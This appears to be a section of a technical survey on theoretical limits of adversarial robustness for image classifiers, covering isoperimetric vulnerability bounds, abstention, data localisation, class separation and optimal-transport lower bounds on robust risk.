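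No better guarantee is possible for all classifiers. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first number exceeds ½. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 can change the label only for inputs whose first number is already that close to ½, which are 6.3% of the total. Under the brightness rule, the same budget makes practically every input vulnerable, because shifting every number by 0.031 moves the average by six of its standard deviations. Vulnerability in ℓ∞ therefore depends heavily on the shape of the classes, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 1 is enough to make a classifier vulnerable whatever their shape.

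Having many classes strengthens the ℓ∞ result somewhat. For a class that evenly fills a thousandth of the cube, roughly as with ImageNet's thousand labels, the guaranteed share at 8/255 rises from 6.3% to about 23%.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for data on the surface of a unit sphere. If the density is bounded relative to the uniform one, the safe core shrinks like exp(−(n−1)ε²/2). They remark that the ℓ∞ guarantee is much stronger there than on the cube, but much of that strength comes from the scale. In 3,072 dimensions, the sphere bound brings the core down to 1.3% of the surface at a budget of about 0.05. A typical coordinate of a point on the sphere is only 0.018, so this budget lets an adversary change every coordinate by nearly three times its usual size, which is a large ℓ∞ change.

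For attacks that change only a few numbers, Shafahi and colleagues use the Talagrand inequality for product distributions instead of the Gaussian map. If the adversary may change k of the n numbers by any amount, the share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). With U = 2, this bound reaches 99% when k is 136 of 3,072 numbers (4.4%) or 950 of 150,528 (0.6%). The rule that uses only the first number is almost safe in ℓ∞ but always vulnerable here, because the adversary can change that number freely. Sparse changes can also be harder to see than their size suggests. In one of Shafahi and colleagues' examples, a photograph of an ox, a sparse perturbation is hidden in the grass, while an ℓ∞ perturbation is visible in the smooth sky.

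### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether larger images are inherently easier to attack, which the ℓ2 bound seems to imply because it does not contain n, while distances between images grow with n. They used "big MNIST", which replaces each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. The digits look the same, but the images have b² times as many dimensions.

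They proved that enlarging the images does not change the fundamental limit once the budget is rescaled. If every classifier for the original digits leaves at least a share p of some class vulnerable at ℓ2 budget ε, then every classifier for the enlarged digits leaves at least p vulnerable at budget bε, and the converse also holds. Enlargement multiplies each image's ℓ2 norm by b, so the rescaled budget is the same fraction of the norm as before.

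The proof builds each kind of classifier from the other. Any classifier for large images can classify small ones if they are enlarged first. By assumption, perturbations of length ε defeat this combined classifier on a share p of the class, and enlarging turns them into perturbations of length bε that defeat the large-image classifier. Conversely, any classifier for small images can classify large ones if each block is averaged first. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε to length ε or less, so the resulting large-image classifier is at least as robust to perturbations of length bε as the small-image classifier is to perturbations of length ε.

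Ordinary training did not preserve this equivalence. Networks trained on the enlarged digits were far more susceptible than networks trained on the originals, and a limit that applies to all classifiers cannot explain that difference. After adversarial training, the budget needed to defeat the network doubled when the image width doubled from 28 pixels to 56, and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks operate near the limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because it would also appear if every network achieved, say, a third of the possible robustness.

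Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 values each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a lower U, because photographs vary more and their neighbouring pixels are less correlated. But photographs are also harder to classify, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

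### Data from a smooth generator

The cube theorem says nothing about enlarged digits, because images made of identical blocks fill no volume and their density is infinite. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid densities altogether. They assume that a generator g, such as a neural network, makes each image from a latent vector z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The generator is smooth in the sense that it has a Lipschitz constant L: moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. (Their full theorem allows a looser kind of smoothness.)

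Each decision region among the images corresponds to a region of latent vectors. If no label covers more than half of the data, the vectors that lead to any other label have probability at least one half, and Gaussian isoperimetry puts most vectors close to them. A latent move of length η/L changes the image by at most η, so the share of images within η of a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

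At η = 2L this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the data so that a typical image has length about √d. With L = 1, the perturbation is 20% of the image's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's answer and don't use true labels, so their argument applies however accurate the classifier is. The most robust classifiers are those whose regions are half-spaces in the latent space, even if those regions look complicated among the images. Classifiers with many small regions are far less robust. If the labels alternate over the latent space like a chessboard whose squares have sides of length 1, a latent move of 0.05 can change the label for at least 99.4% of vectors when d is 100, compared with 4% for two equal half-spaces.

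The perturbed image in this theorem is one the generator could have produced. An adversary who may leave the generator's range has more options, but a defender can limit the damage by giving every input the label of the nearest generated image. If x is a generated image and x′ is a perturbed copy of it, the generated image nearest to x′ is no farther from x′ than x is, so it lies within twice the perturbation's length of x. With this defence, the smallest harmful perturbation that takes an image outside the range is at least half as long as the smallest one that keeps it inside.

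Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for CIFAR-10 with a generator that takes 100 latent numbers. For any classifier, a quarter of the images should have a harmful perturbation no longer than a tenth of the image's own length as a vector. Such a change can be plainly visible, since spread evenly over a mid-grey image it shifts every pixel by 13 of 255 brightness steps. Actual networks were much less robust than the bound allows. For an adversarially trained one, a fiftieth of that length was enough for a quarter of the images. The bound may be loose because a single constant L describes the generator's steepest behaviour. The generator also only approximates the distribution of photographs, but Fawzi and colleagues show that this adds to the bound on the average distance no more than the average distance generated images would have to move to match the real ones.

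### When people are the classifier

A theorem that holds for every classifier also applies to people classifying images. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that either small changes to natural images can fool people, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions. They suggest that good image models may need to have few latent dimensions or be discontinuous, for example by using a separate generator for each class.

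The cube theorem leads to the same choice. If people correctly recognise a class of images under every perturbation of ℓ2 length 10, the peak density U of that class must be at least 10¹³⁸. Shafahi and colleagues use this perturbation length in their illustrations.

Another theorem by Fawzi and colleagues concerns two classifiers that disagree on a share δ of the data, provided no label covers close to half of it. At a budget of 2L, at least 83% − 2δ of the images each have a perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another. But if one classifier is a person, the perturbation changes the person's answer too. The theorem therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples change networks' answers but not people's.

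### Spread within classes and gaps between them

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) treats one class at a time and covers a wider range of distributions. It assumes that the class distribution μ satisfies a transportation-cost inequality with constant σ. Under this inequality, μ can be transformed into its restriction to a set A by moving points a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ(A))).

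Let B be the points that the classifier labels as some other class, and S the points more than ε away from B. Turning μ restricted to B into μ restricted to S requires moving everything by at least ε. Going by way of μ itself costs at most the sum of two such bounds, so

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/μ(B))) + σ√(2 ln(1/μ(S))).

The first term is the critical budget, again 3.03σ at a 1% error rate. Once ε exceeds it, the upper bound on S falls as ε grows, and at twice the critical budget no more than 1% of the class is safe. For Gaussian data σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, which is why Dohmatob calls the critical budget slightly above the natural noise level. The inequality still holds after a smooth map, with σ multiplied by the map's Lipschitz constant. Data from Fawzi and colleagues' generators therefore satisfy it with σ = L, and uniform data on the cube satisfy it with σ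 = 0.40.

Dohmatob's theorem requires the classifier to make some errors, and the critical budget grows without limit as the error rate falls to zero. The proof also works without errors if B is everything outside a decision region that holds at most half of the probability, which makes the first term only 1.18σ. But the inequality must then hold for all the data together, which is impossible if there is a gap between the classes. Moving a small share t of the probability across a gap of width D has a transport cost of D√t, while the inequality allows only a cost proportional to t.

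Each of the concentric spheres, for example, satisfies the inequality with a small σ, yet a perfect classifier exists and is robust to perturbations of up to half the gap between them. A generator with a Lipschitz constant rules out such gaps because its output changes continuously with the latent vector. On the cube, a modest U has the same effect because two classes without dense peaks cannot be far apart.

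### Density, dimension and hidden perturbations

Shafahi and colleagues list several ways to escape their theorems. One is for a class to have an extremely high density, which is surprisingly easy in many dimensions. Suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube in which each of 3,072 numbers ranges over only 0.9 of the scale. Its density is about 10¹⁴¹, high enough that the bound guarantees nothing at a budget of 10. Even their weaker theorem, which guarantees only that some member of the class is vulnerable, does not apply, because at that budget it requires the class to fill at least 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ of the full cube, and this class fills less. High density removes the guarantee of vulnerability but does not ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two dense classes may still touch. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' measurements of image classes show that the bound guarantees nothing for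 those classes either.

The theorem also doesn't cover data confined to a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, because their density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the data positive volume, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. This helps little when the noise is faint. If the noise shifts each number by at most 0.03, the density can still be as high as (1/0.06)ⁿ, and for 3,072 numbers the theorem then requires a budget above 52 in a cube whose opposite corners are 55 apart. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem is a more serious obstacle for low-dimensional data, since it applies to a surface of any dimension. It becomes weaker as the latent dimension falls, so a small number of latent dimensions helps the defender, as does a generator with jumps, but a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube is not enough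 by itself.

Compressing or coarsening an image before classifying it can discard changes that an adversary would exploit. Shafahi and colleagues list this as a possible way around the limit on robustness, but a compressor followed by a network is itself a classifier of the original images, so a limit on all classifiers still applies. Compression can therefore make a network more robust, but only up to that limit.

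Finally, Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier may escape attack because harmful perturbations are too hard to find. This difficulty leaves the robust risk unchanged, and it protects the classifier only until attackers find a better search method.

### What a "don't know" answer buys

A classifier that may decline to answer does not have to assign a class to every input. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out in *Playing it Safe* that in many safety-critical uses, declining to classify an adversarial example is less harmful than misclassifying it. Shafahi and colleagues note that an adversary can still disrupt such a classifier by perturbing ordinary inputs so that it declines to classify them.

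*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that giving a classifier a "don't know" option can at most double the ε at which robustness is achievable. Here, a classifier with this option is robust on an input if it labels the clean input correctly and, for every change within ε, either gives the right label or declines. Any such classifier can be turned into one that always answers and is robust at ε/2. When the original declines an input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the original does label, and copies that label. The search succeeds because the clean input is within this range. The copied label is correct because any input the search finds is within ε of the clean input, where the original never gives a wrong label.

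So if no ordinary classifier can reach a certain robust risk at budget ε, no classifier with a "don't know" option can reach it at 2ε. Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors of adversarial examples, and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied that ordinary classifiers could be far more robust than any then known. Later attacks broke many of those detectors. The search in the construction is usually too slow to run, so the result does not extend to limits based on computational hardness.

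With the brightness rule and a budget of 1, only about 0.05% of inputs are safe. If the classifier declines whenever an input is within 0.5 of the boundary, the safe share rises to 8%, but the classifier also declines 92% of unperturbed inputs. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that such a trade-off exists for two-class problems whichever region the classifier declines in.

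Declining to answer can help much more when the adversary is not limited to a fixed distance. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) consider attacks on the features that a network computes from an image. Small changes to an image can move its features a long way, so the paper allows the adversary to move them any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace of low dimension. Any classifier that must always answer then has at least one class in which nearly every member can be attacked successfully with probability close to one half or higher. The argument is again about volume. In a large enough ball, some label covers at most half of the points, and a random direction from almost any member of that class leads to another label with probability near one half.

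Their defence gives an input the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a threshold distance τ, and otherwise declines to classify it. The adversary can cause an error only if its random line passes within τ of a training example from another class. When the classes are far apart relative to τ, the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of feature dimensions. Tramèr's factor of two does not apply because his proof requires an adversary who can reach every point within some distance. This adversary can reach very distant points, but only in a few directions.

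## The case that natural data permit a robust classifier

Human vision withstands pixel changes too faint to see, which is hard to reconcile with theorems implying that every classifier is vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue that these theorems assume data spread over much of the input space, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of it. In slides for the paper, Pal and colleagues call the impossibility results "vacuous for natural data-distributions".

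A distribution is localised if most of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. The 2023 paper calls such data "concentrated". *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) uses "localised" instead, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, a different property. For example, data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length a become more localised as a shrinks, but the same bound on their concentration function in Hamming distance holds for every a.

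### How a robust classifier confines the data

A class is localised with parameters C, ε and δ if some set contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has volume at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. Pal and colleagues prove that if a classifier has robust risk δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε, at least one class is localised in this sense.

The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Robust risk is an average over the classes, so some class has a robust risk of at most δ. Let A be the decision region for that class. As in the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the class members that no change within the budget can push out of A lie in a safe core, A₋ε, which must contain at least 1 − δ of the class.

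To compare volumes, put a ball of radius ε around every point of the core. All these balls lie inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volume of such thickened sets, then gives

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A₋ε)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n),

where B is the unit ball. Since A fits inside B, replacing Vol(B) with Vol(A) keeps the inequality true, and rearranging it gives

Vol(A₋ε) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

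In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the core makes up at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the decision region's volume. If K classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ.

Shafahi and colleagues show that a class of modest density cannot fit into the core, and Pal and colleagues show that a class that does fit must be extremely dense somewhere. The second theorem therefore does not establish that a robust classifier for photographs exists. Pal and colleagues take human vision as evidence that one does, and infer that photographs must be localised.

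The condition is also weaker than it sounds. The proof assumes that no perturbation within the budget can push an input out of the unit ball, so all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. Every distribution in this setting is therefore localised, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem only tightens the constant from the volume of the unit ball to the volume of the decision region.

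The 2024 paper drops this assumption for adversaries who can change k of an image's n pixels by any amount. The volume limit becomes C·exp(−k²/n), with C at least 1. For an adversary who changes 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, the limit is at least 0.81, which rules out very little.

### Separation between classes

Localisation is not sufficient for robustness, because dense classes may still overlap. Pal and colleagues therefore define strongly localised distributions. In these, each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. For any such distribution, there is a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ.

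The classifier gives label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set. It labels the remaining points arbitrarily. If a member of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from the other sets, then after a change of length ε it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same. The only inputs at risk are the fraction δ outside S_k and the fraction γ too close to another set. The 2024 paper shows that the argument works for any measure of distance.

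No step of this proof uses volume. Separation between the classes is what makes the classifier robust.

Pydi and Jog point out that the robust risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. So in general a distance of ε is not enough, although Pal and colleagues suggest that it might be with a cleverer construction.

A variant of one of their examples shows that the earlier bounds can become uninformative when the data are localised. When points are spread evenly over a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, almost all of them lie within 0.1 of the equator. Suppose instead that one class clusters around the north pole and the other around the south pole, with distances from each class's pole spread evenly between 0 and π/2. The density is then infinite at the poles, so the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can reach the equator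 from only 6.4% of inputs.

Pal and colleagues argue that photographs have this kind of separation, because a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to turn it into a picture of a cat. The expanded set of clear cat pictures should therefore contain few dogs. The argument is reasonable for very small budgets, and it covers images that nobody has collected. But it relies on human robustness, which experiments can test only against the changes that someone has tried. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are localised, but it is unclear whether they are also separated in the required way.

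### Data near subspaces

Pal and colleagues also consider data near flat subspaces. In their simplest example, inputs are lists of n numbers between −1 and 1. One class lies in a thin slab where the first number is nearly zero, and the other lies in a thin slab where the second number is nearly zero. For slabs of thickness t and a perturbation budget ε, a classifier exists with robust risk of at most t/2 + 2ε, because only inputs near the crossing of the slabs are vulnerable. If the slabs are very thin and ε is 0.01, this bound is about 2%. The paper's formula for the rate of localisation is positive only if t is below e⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻¹³³⁴ when n is 3,072, but the classifier is robust even when the slabs are far thicker.

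They then build a usable classifier for classes near low-dimensional subspaces. It approximates an input by a combination of training images, keeping the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients low. The dual of this problem is equivalent to projecting a scaled copy of the input onto a polytope whose faces correspond to training images. The classifier takes a majority vote among the images for the face where the projection lands. All inputs that project onto the same face get the same label, so the polyhedron they form is a certificate, meaning a region in which the label provably cannot change. This polyhedron can extend a long way in some directions.

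The subspace classifier was about 97% accurate on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, with 10,000 training images. Pal and colleagues compared it with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a network's answers on noisy copies of the input and certifies a ball around it. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below chance at a radius of about 0.06. Attacks confined to the polyhedra could not change the subspace classifier's labels, but they drove the smoothed network's actual accuracy below chance at a radius of about 0.4. This comparison favours the subspace classifier because the attacks never leave the polyhedra. Unrestricted attacks did fool it. The method also assumes that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not be true of real images.

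### Classes at a distance from each other

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, leave volume out and work with distance alone. They call a distribution r-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and give x the label with the smallest value. Each f_i has Lipschitz constant 1/r, because moving x by some distance changes its distance to any set by no more than that.

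If x belongs to class y, then f_y(x) = 0 and every other class's value is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r.

Suppose the only possible inputs are five numbers, with 0, 1 and 7 in the class "red" and 3 and 4 in the class "blue". The smallest gap between the classes is 2, so r = 1. At the input 1, the distances to red and blue are 0 and 2. If an adversary moves the input to 1.9, the distances become 0.9 and 1.1, and the classifier still answers red. The classifier switches labels at 2 and 5.5. Another classifier that switched at 1.05 and 6.95 would be just as accurate on the five inputs, but changing 1 or 7 by 0.06 could make it answer blue.

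Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, which is the radius up to which the construction is robust on the training set.

| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Robust radius |
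|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The radius exceeds the perturbation budget every time, though by only 50% for SVHN. Yang and colleagues first removed a few bad examples, including a house number labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and three animal pictures labelled as both cat and dog. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such images.

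### What a sample can hide

The measurements cover only collected inputs, while the theorem concerns all possible ones. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is also easy to reach, since two images need to differ by only 54 of 255 brightness steps in one of their 3,072 numbers.

Yang and colleagues' control experiment shows how little we can infer from a sample. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still four times the perturbation budget. They take the drop as evidence that real classes are better separated than random ones. But the theorem also guarantees a classifier that is perfectly robust on the randomly labelled sample, even though no classifier could predict the random label of a new image.

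The two Gaussian classes from the first worked example are a sharper example of this. In a sample of 25,000 inputs from each class in 3,072 dimensions, the closest pair from different classes will be more than 70σ apart, so some classifier is robust on the sample to changes of 35σ. But no classifier can have a robust risk below 50% on the distribution itself at 3σ.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that images close to another class, if they exist, must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lay within twice the budget of a differently labelled training image, which supports the narrower conclusion that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images should. New images could still lie closer to images of another class outside the training set.

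Other evidence is also limited to finite samples. Pal and colleagues applied their sufficient condition to the CIFAR-10 test set and note that the result holds only for those images. Optimal-transport bounds that allow zero robust error at the usual budgets also come from finite samples. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but only for a given classifier on a finite sample. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) directly addresses the difference between the sample and the distribution, and describes it as a fundamental challenge.

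### From existence to a trained classifier

Training may fail to find a robust classifier even if one exists. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it reached 99.99% accuracy on those test images under attack. A network with the same design and training method, but trained without the test images, reached 41.75%. The first result shows that such a network can fit all the collected images robustly, but it does not show that training can produce a network that is robust on new images.

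Changes to training can reduce the shortfall. Yang and colleagues took a method that penalises changes in the output near each training image and added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and the robust generalisation gap shrank from 43 percentage points to 26. They attribute the remaining conflict between accuracy and robustness to current training methods, but their experiments do not rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

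The distance construction is no easier to learn, because it needs every possible member of each class. Using only the training examples instead gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. In the example with five numbers, this rule would label 7 blue if 7 were missing from the training set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that, even when classes are well separated, an input can lie closer to examples of another class than to those of its own.

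More data make classifiers more robust, but not always enough. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that where labels are partly random, a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour remains non-robust however large the sample. If the classifier instead takes a vote among a number of neighbours that grows quickly with the sample, its robustness converges to that of the most accurate possible classifier. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives methods that, as the data grow without limit, reach the highest possible accuracy and are more robust where the classes are farther apart.

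*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites human vision as proof that robust classifiers exist, but shows that they can be impossible to learn from a finite sample. For any training-set size, there are distributions on which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning one that is both accurate and robust is impossible. In these distributions, one tiny feature always matches the label, so a learner can be accurate by using it alone, but an adversary can easily change it.

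The width of the gap between classes affects how much data a learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the dimension if the gap is only just wide enough for the budget, but it need not depend on the dimension if the gap is wider.

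The sets in Pal and colleagues' theorem can also be too complicated to use. Their 2024 classifier replaces them with boxes and gives each input the label of the box that takes the fewest pixel changes to reach. On MNIST, it certified at least half of the test images against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. Pal and colleagues report that the boxes are harder to learn for more complicated images.

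### Gaussian classes inside a pretrained network

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the sufficient condition computable by assuming that each class is Gaussian. The set S_k is then an ellipsoid around the class's mean that contains 1 − δ of the class's probability.

The condition on these ellipsoids can fail even when a highly robust classifier exists. Suppose two classes have noise σ in each of 3,072 coordinates and means 20σ apart. At a budget of 5σ, the linear rule has a robust risk of about 3 in 10 million. But a ball that holds 99% of a class has a radius of 57σ, so the two balls overlap heavily and the condition does not guarantee any robustness.

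Emmanouilidis and colleagues certify a classifier that scores each class by how well the input matches a Gaussian fitted to that class. The certificate compares the best score's lead over the second best with how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. For photographs, they apply the classifier to features computed by a pretrained network, which they adjust to make each class's features roughly Gaussian. They measure the remaining mismatch between the true features and the fitted Gaussians by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If this divergence is κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 the guarantee disappears.

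On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90.1% accuracy on clean images and 78.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method they list. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy is 45.7% at a budget of 1, well below the 67.0% of a slower method that first cleans the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The new certificates also depend on the network's local Lipschitz constant, which they only estimate. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large, so their certified accuracies are not strict guarantees.

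## The case that overlapping classes and fragile features set a price in accuracy

When some inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, every classifier must make robust errors, and more data, computing power or parameters cannot remove them. A classifier that minimises these errors may have to give up some accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Counting the pairs an adversary can confuse

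If an input from class 0 and an input from class 1 lie within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so an adversary can move either input there. Any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs, so no classifier can be both correct and robust on the pair.

Suppose a sample has 100 points in each class and contains ten such pairs, with no point in more than one pair. Every classifier makes at least one robust error on each pair, so it makes at least 10 on the 200 points, or 5%. The errors add up this way only because the pairs are disjoint. If all ten pairs shared one point of class 0, a classifier could make just one robust error, on that point, for a rate of 0.5%.

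The best bound of this kind comes from a maximum matching, the largest possible set of disjoint close pairs, and it is exact. If the maximum matching has ten pairs, a theorem of König and Egerváry guarantees that there are ten points that include at least one member of every close pair. Without those ten points, no two points of opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other. A classifier can then give each remaining point's label to everything within ε of it without conflict, so it makes at most ten robust errors.

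Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved the same result for any two equally common classes. In place of a matching they use a coupling, which pairs off all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other. Let D_ε be the smallest share of pairs more than 2ε apart that any coupling can achieve. Then

minimum robust risk = ½(1 − D_ε).

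In the sample above, D_ε is 0.9 if ten pairs is the maximum, which gives 5% again.

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof that also describes the optimal robust classifier. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of classes 0 and 1. By a theorem of Strassen, D_ε is also the largest value of p₁(A) − p₀(A_2ε) over all closed sets A, where A_2ε is the 2ε-expansion of A. Given a set A that attains this value, the classifier labels the ε-expansion of A as 1 and everything else as 0. A change within the budget cannot move a class 1 point in A out of the region labelled 1, or move a class 0 point from outside A_2ε into that region. The robust risk is therefore at most ½(1 − p₁(A) + p₀(A_2ε)), which equals ½(1 − D_ε).

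With a budget of zero, the formula gives the Bayes risk, the lowest standard risk any classifier can reach. If some coupling pairs every input with one from the other class within 2ε, the minimum is 50%, and guessing does as well as any classifier. Unlike the isoperimetric bounds for imperfect classifiers, this bound can be positive even when a classifier with zero standard risk exists.

### Why the linear rule is optimal for two Gaussian classes

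The earlier example had two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ has length 3σ, and a linear rule whose robust risk is Φ((ε − 3σ)/σ). Bhagoji and colleagues prove that no rule has a lower robust risk. They consider an adversary who moves every input a distance ε straight towards the other class. The shifted classes are still Gaussian with the same noise, but each mean is only 3σ − ε from the midpoint. Telling them apart is an ordinary classification problem whose Bayes risk is also Φ((ε − 3σ)/σ).

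At ε = 2σ, for example, the shifted classes share 31.7% of their probability. This overlap pairs inputs from opposite classes that were 2ε apart before the shift. A classifier can be robustly correct on only one input in each pair, so the minimum robust risk is half of 31.7%, or 15.9%.

The same linear rule is optimal at every budget below 3σ here, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. This is because the ℓ2 norm and the noise are both the same in every direction. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best rule can change. Suppose the first coordinate of θ is 2σ and each of the other 3,071 is 0.05σ. An adversary who may change every coordinate by 0.05σ can remove the difference between the classes in all the weak coordinates, so the optimal robust rule gives them no weight.

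| Rule | Standard risk | Robust risk at ℓ∞ budget 0.05σ |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of all coordinates | 0.03% | 12.7% |
| First coordinate only | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Together, the weak coordinates are more informative than the strong one, but a robust classifier cannot rely on them. No amount of training data would change either row of the table.

A difference in spread between the classes can have a similar effect, as Pydi and Jog showed in one dimension. Take two classes centred at zero with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The most accurate rule assigns inputs within 1.57 of zero to the narrower class. At a budget of 0.5, the boundary for the best robust rule is 2.24. Using this wider boundary lowers robust risk from 39.7% to 36.0% but raises standard risk from 25.8% to 28.5%.

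### The minimum for collections of images

For a finite set of images, a computer can find the minimum error by measuring the distance between every pair from opposite classes and solving the matching problem. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They then compared the minimum error with the errors of adversarially trained networks under an ℓ2 attack.

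The networks made more errors than the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, with the widest gap on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were the farthest apart, in the sense that an adversary would need the largest budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Overlap between the collected images therefore cannot explain why training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10.

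Pydi and Jog computed the minimum robust risk for another pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found that it stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the commonly used 8/255. When they added Gaussian noise around every image, the minimum was at least 25% at an ℓ2 budget of 3. But they set the noise's standard deviation to half the average distance between images of the two classes. In every coordinate, that is several times the whole range from black to white, so the 25% is weak evidence about recognisable photographs.

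As with the Gaussian sample discussed earlier, a minimum computed from collected images can be far below the true minimum for the distribution.

### More than two classes, and other losses

With more than two classes, counting the pairs of inputs that an adversary can bring together is not enough to determine the best achievable robust accuracy. For example, suppose three inputs, one from each of three classes, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. At a budget of 0.55, an adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right at least half the time on each input. Above a budget of about 0.58, the adversary can move all three inputs to the centre, and no classifier can be right on more than a third of them on average.

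Computing the exact bound therefore requires considering every group of classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) notes that restricting the calculation to small groups reduces the computation and still gives a valid lower bound, though perhaps a looser one.

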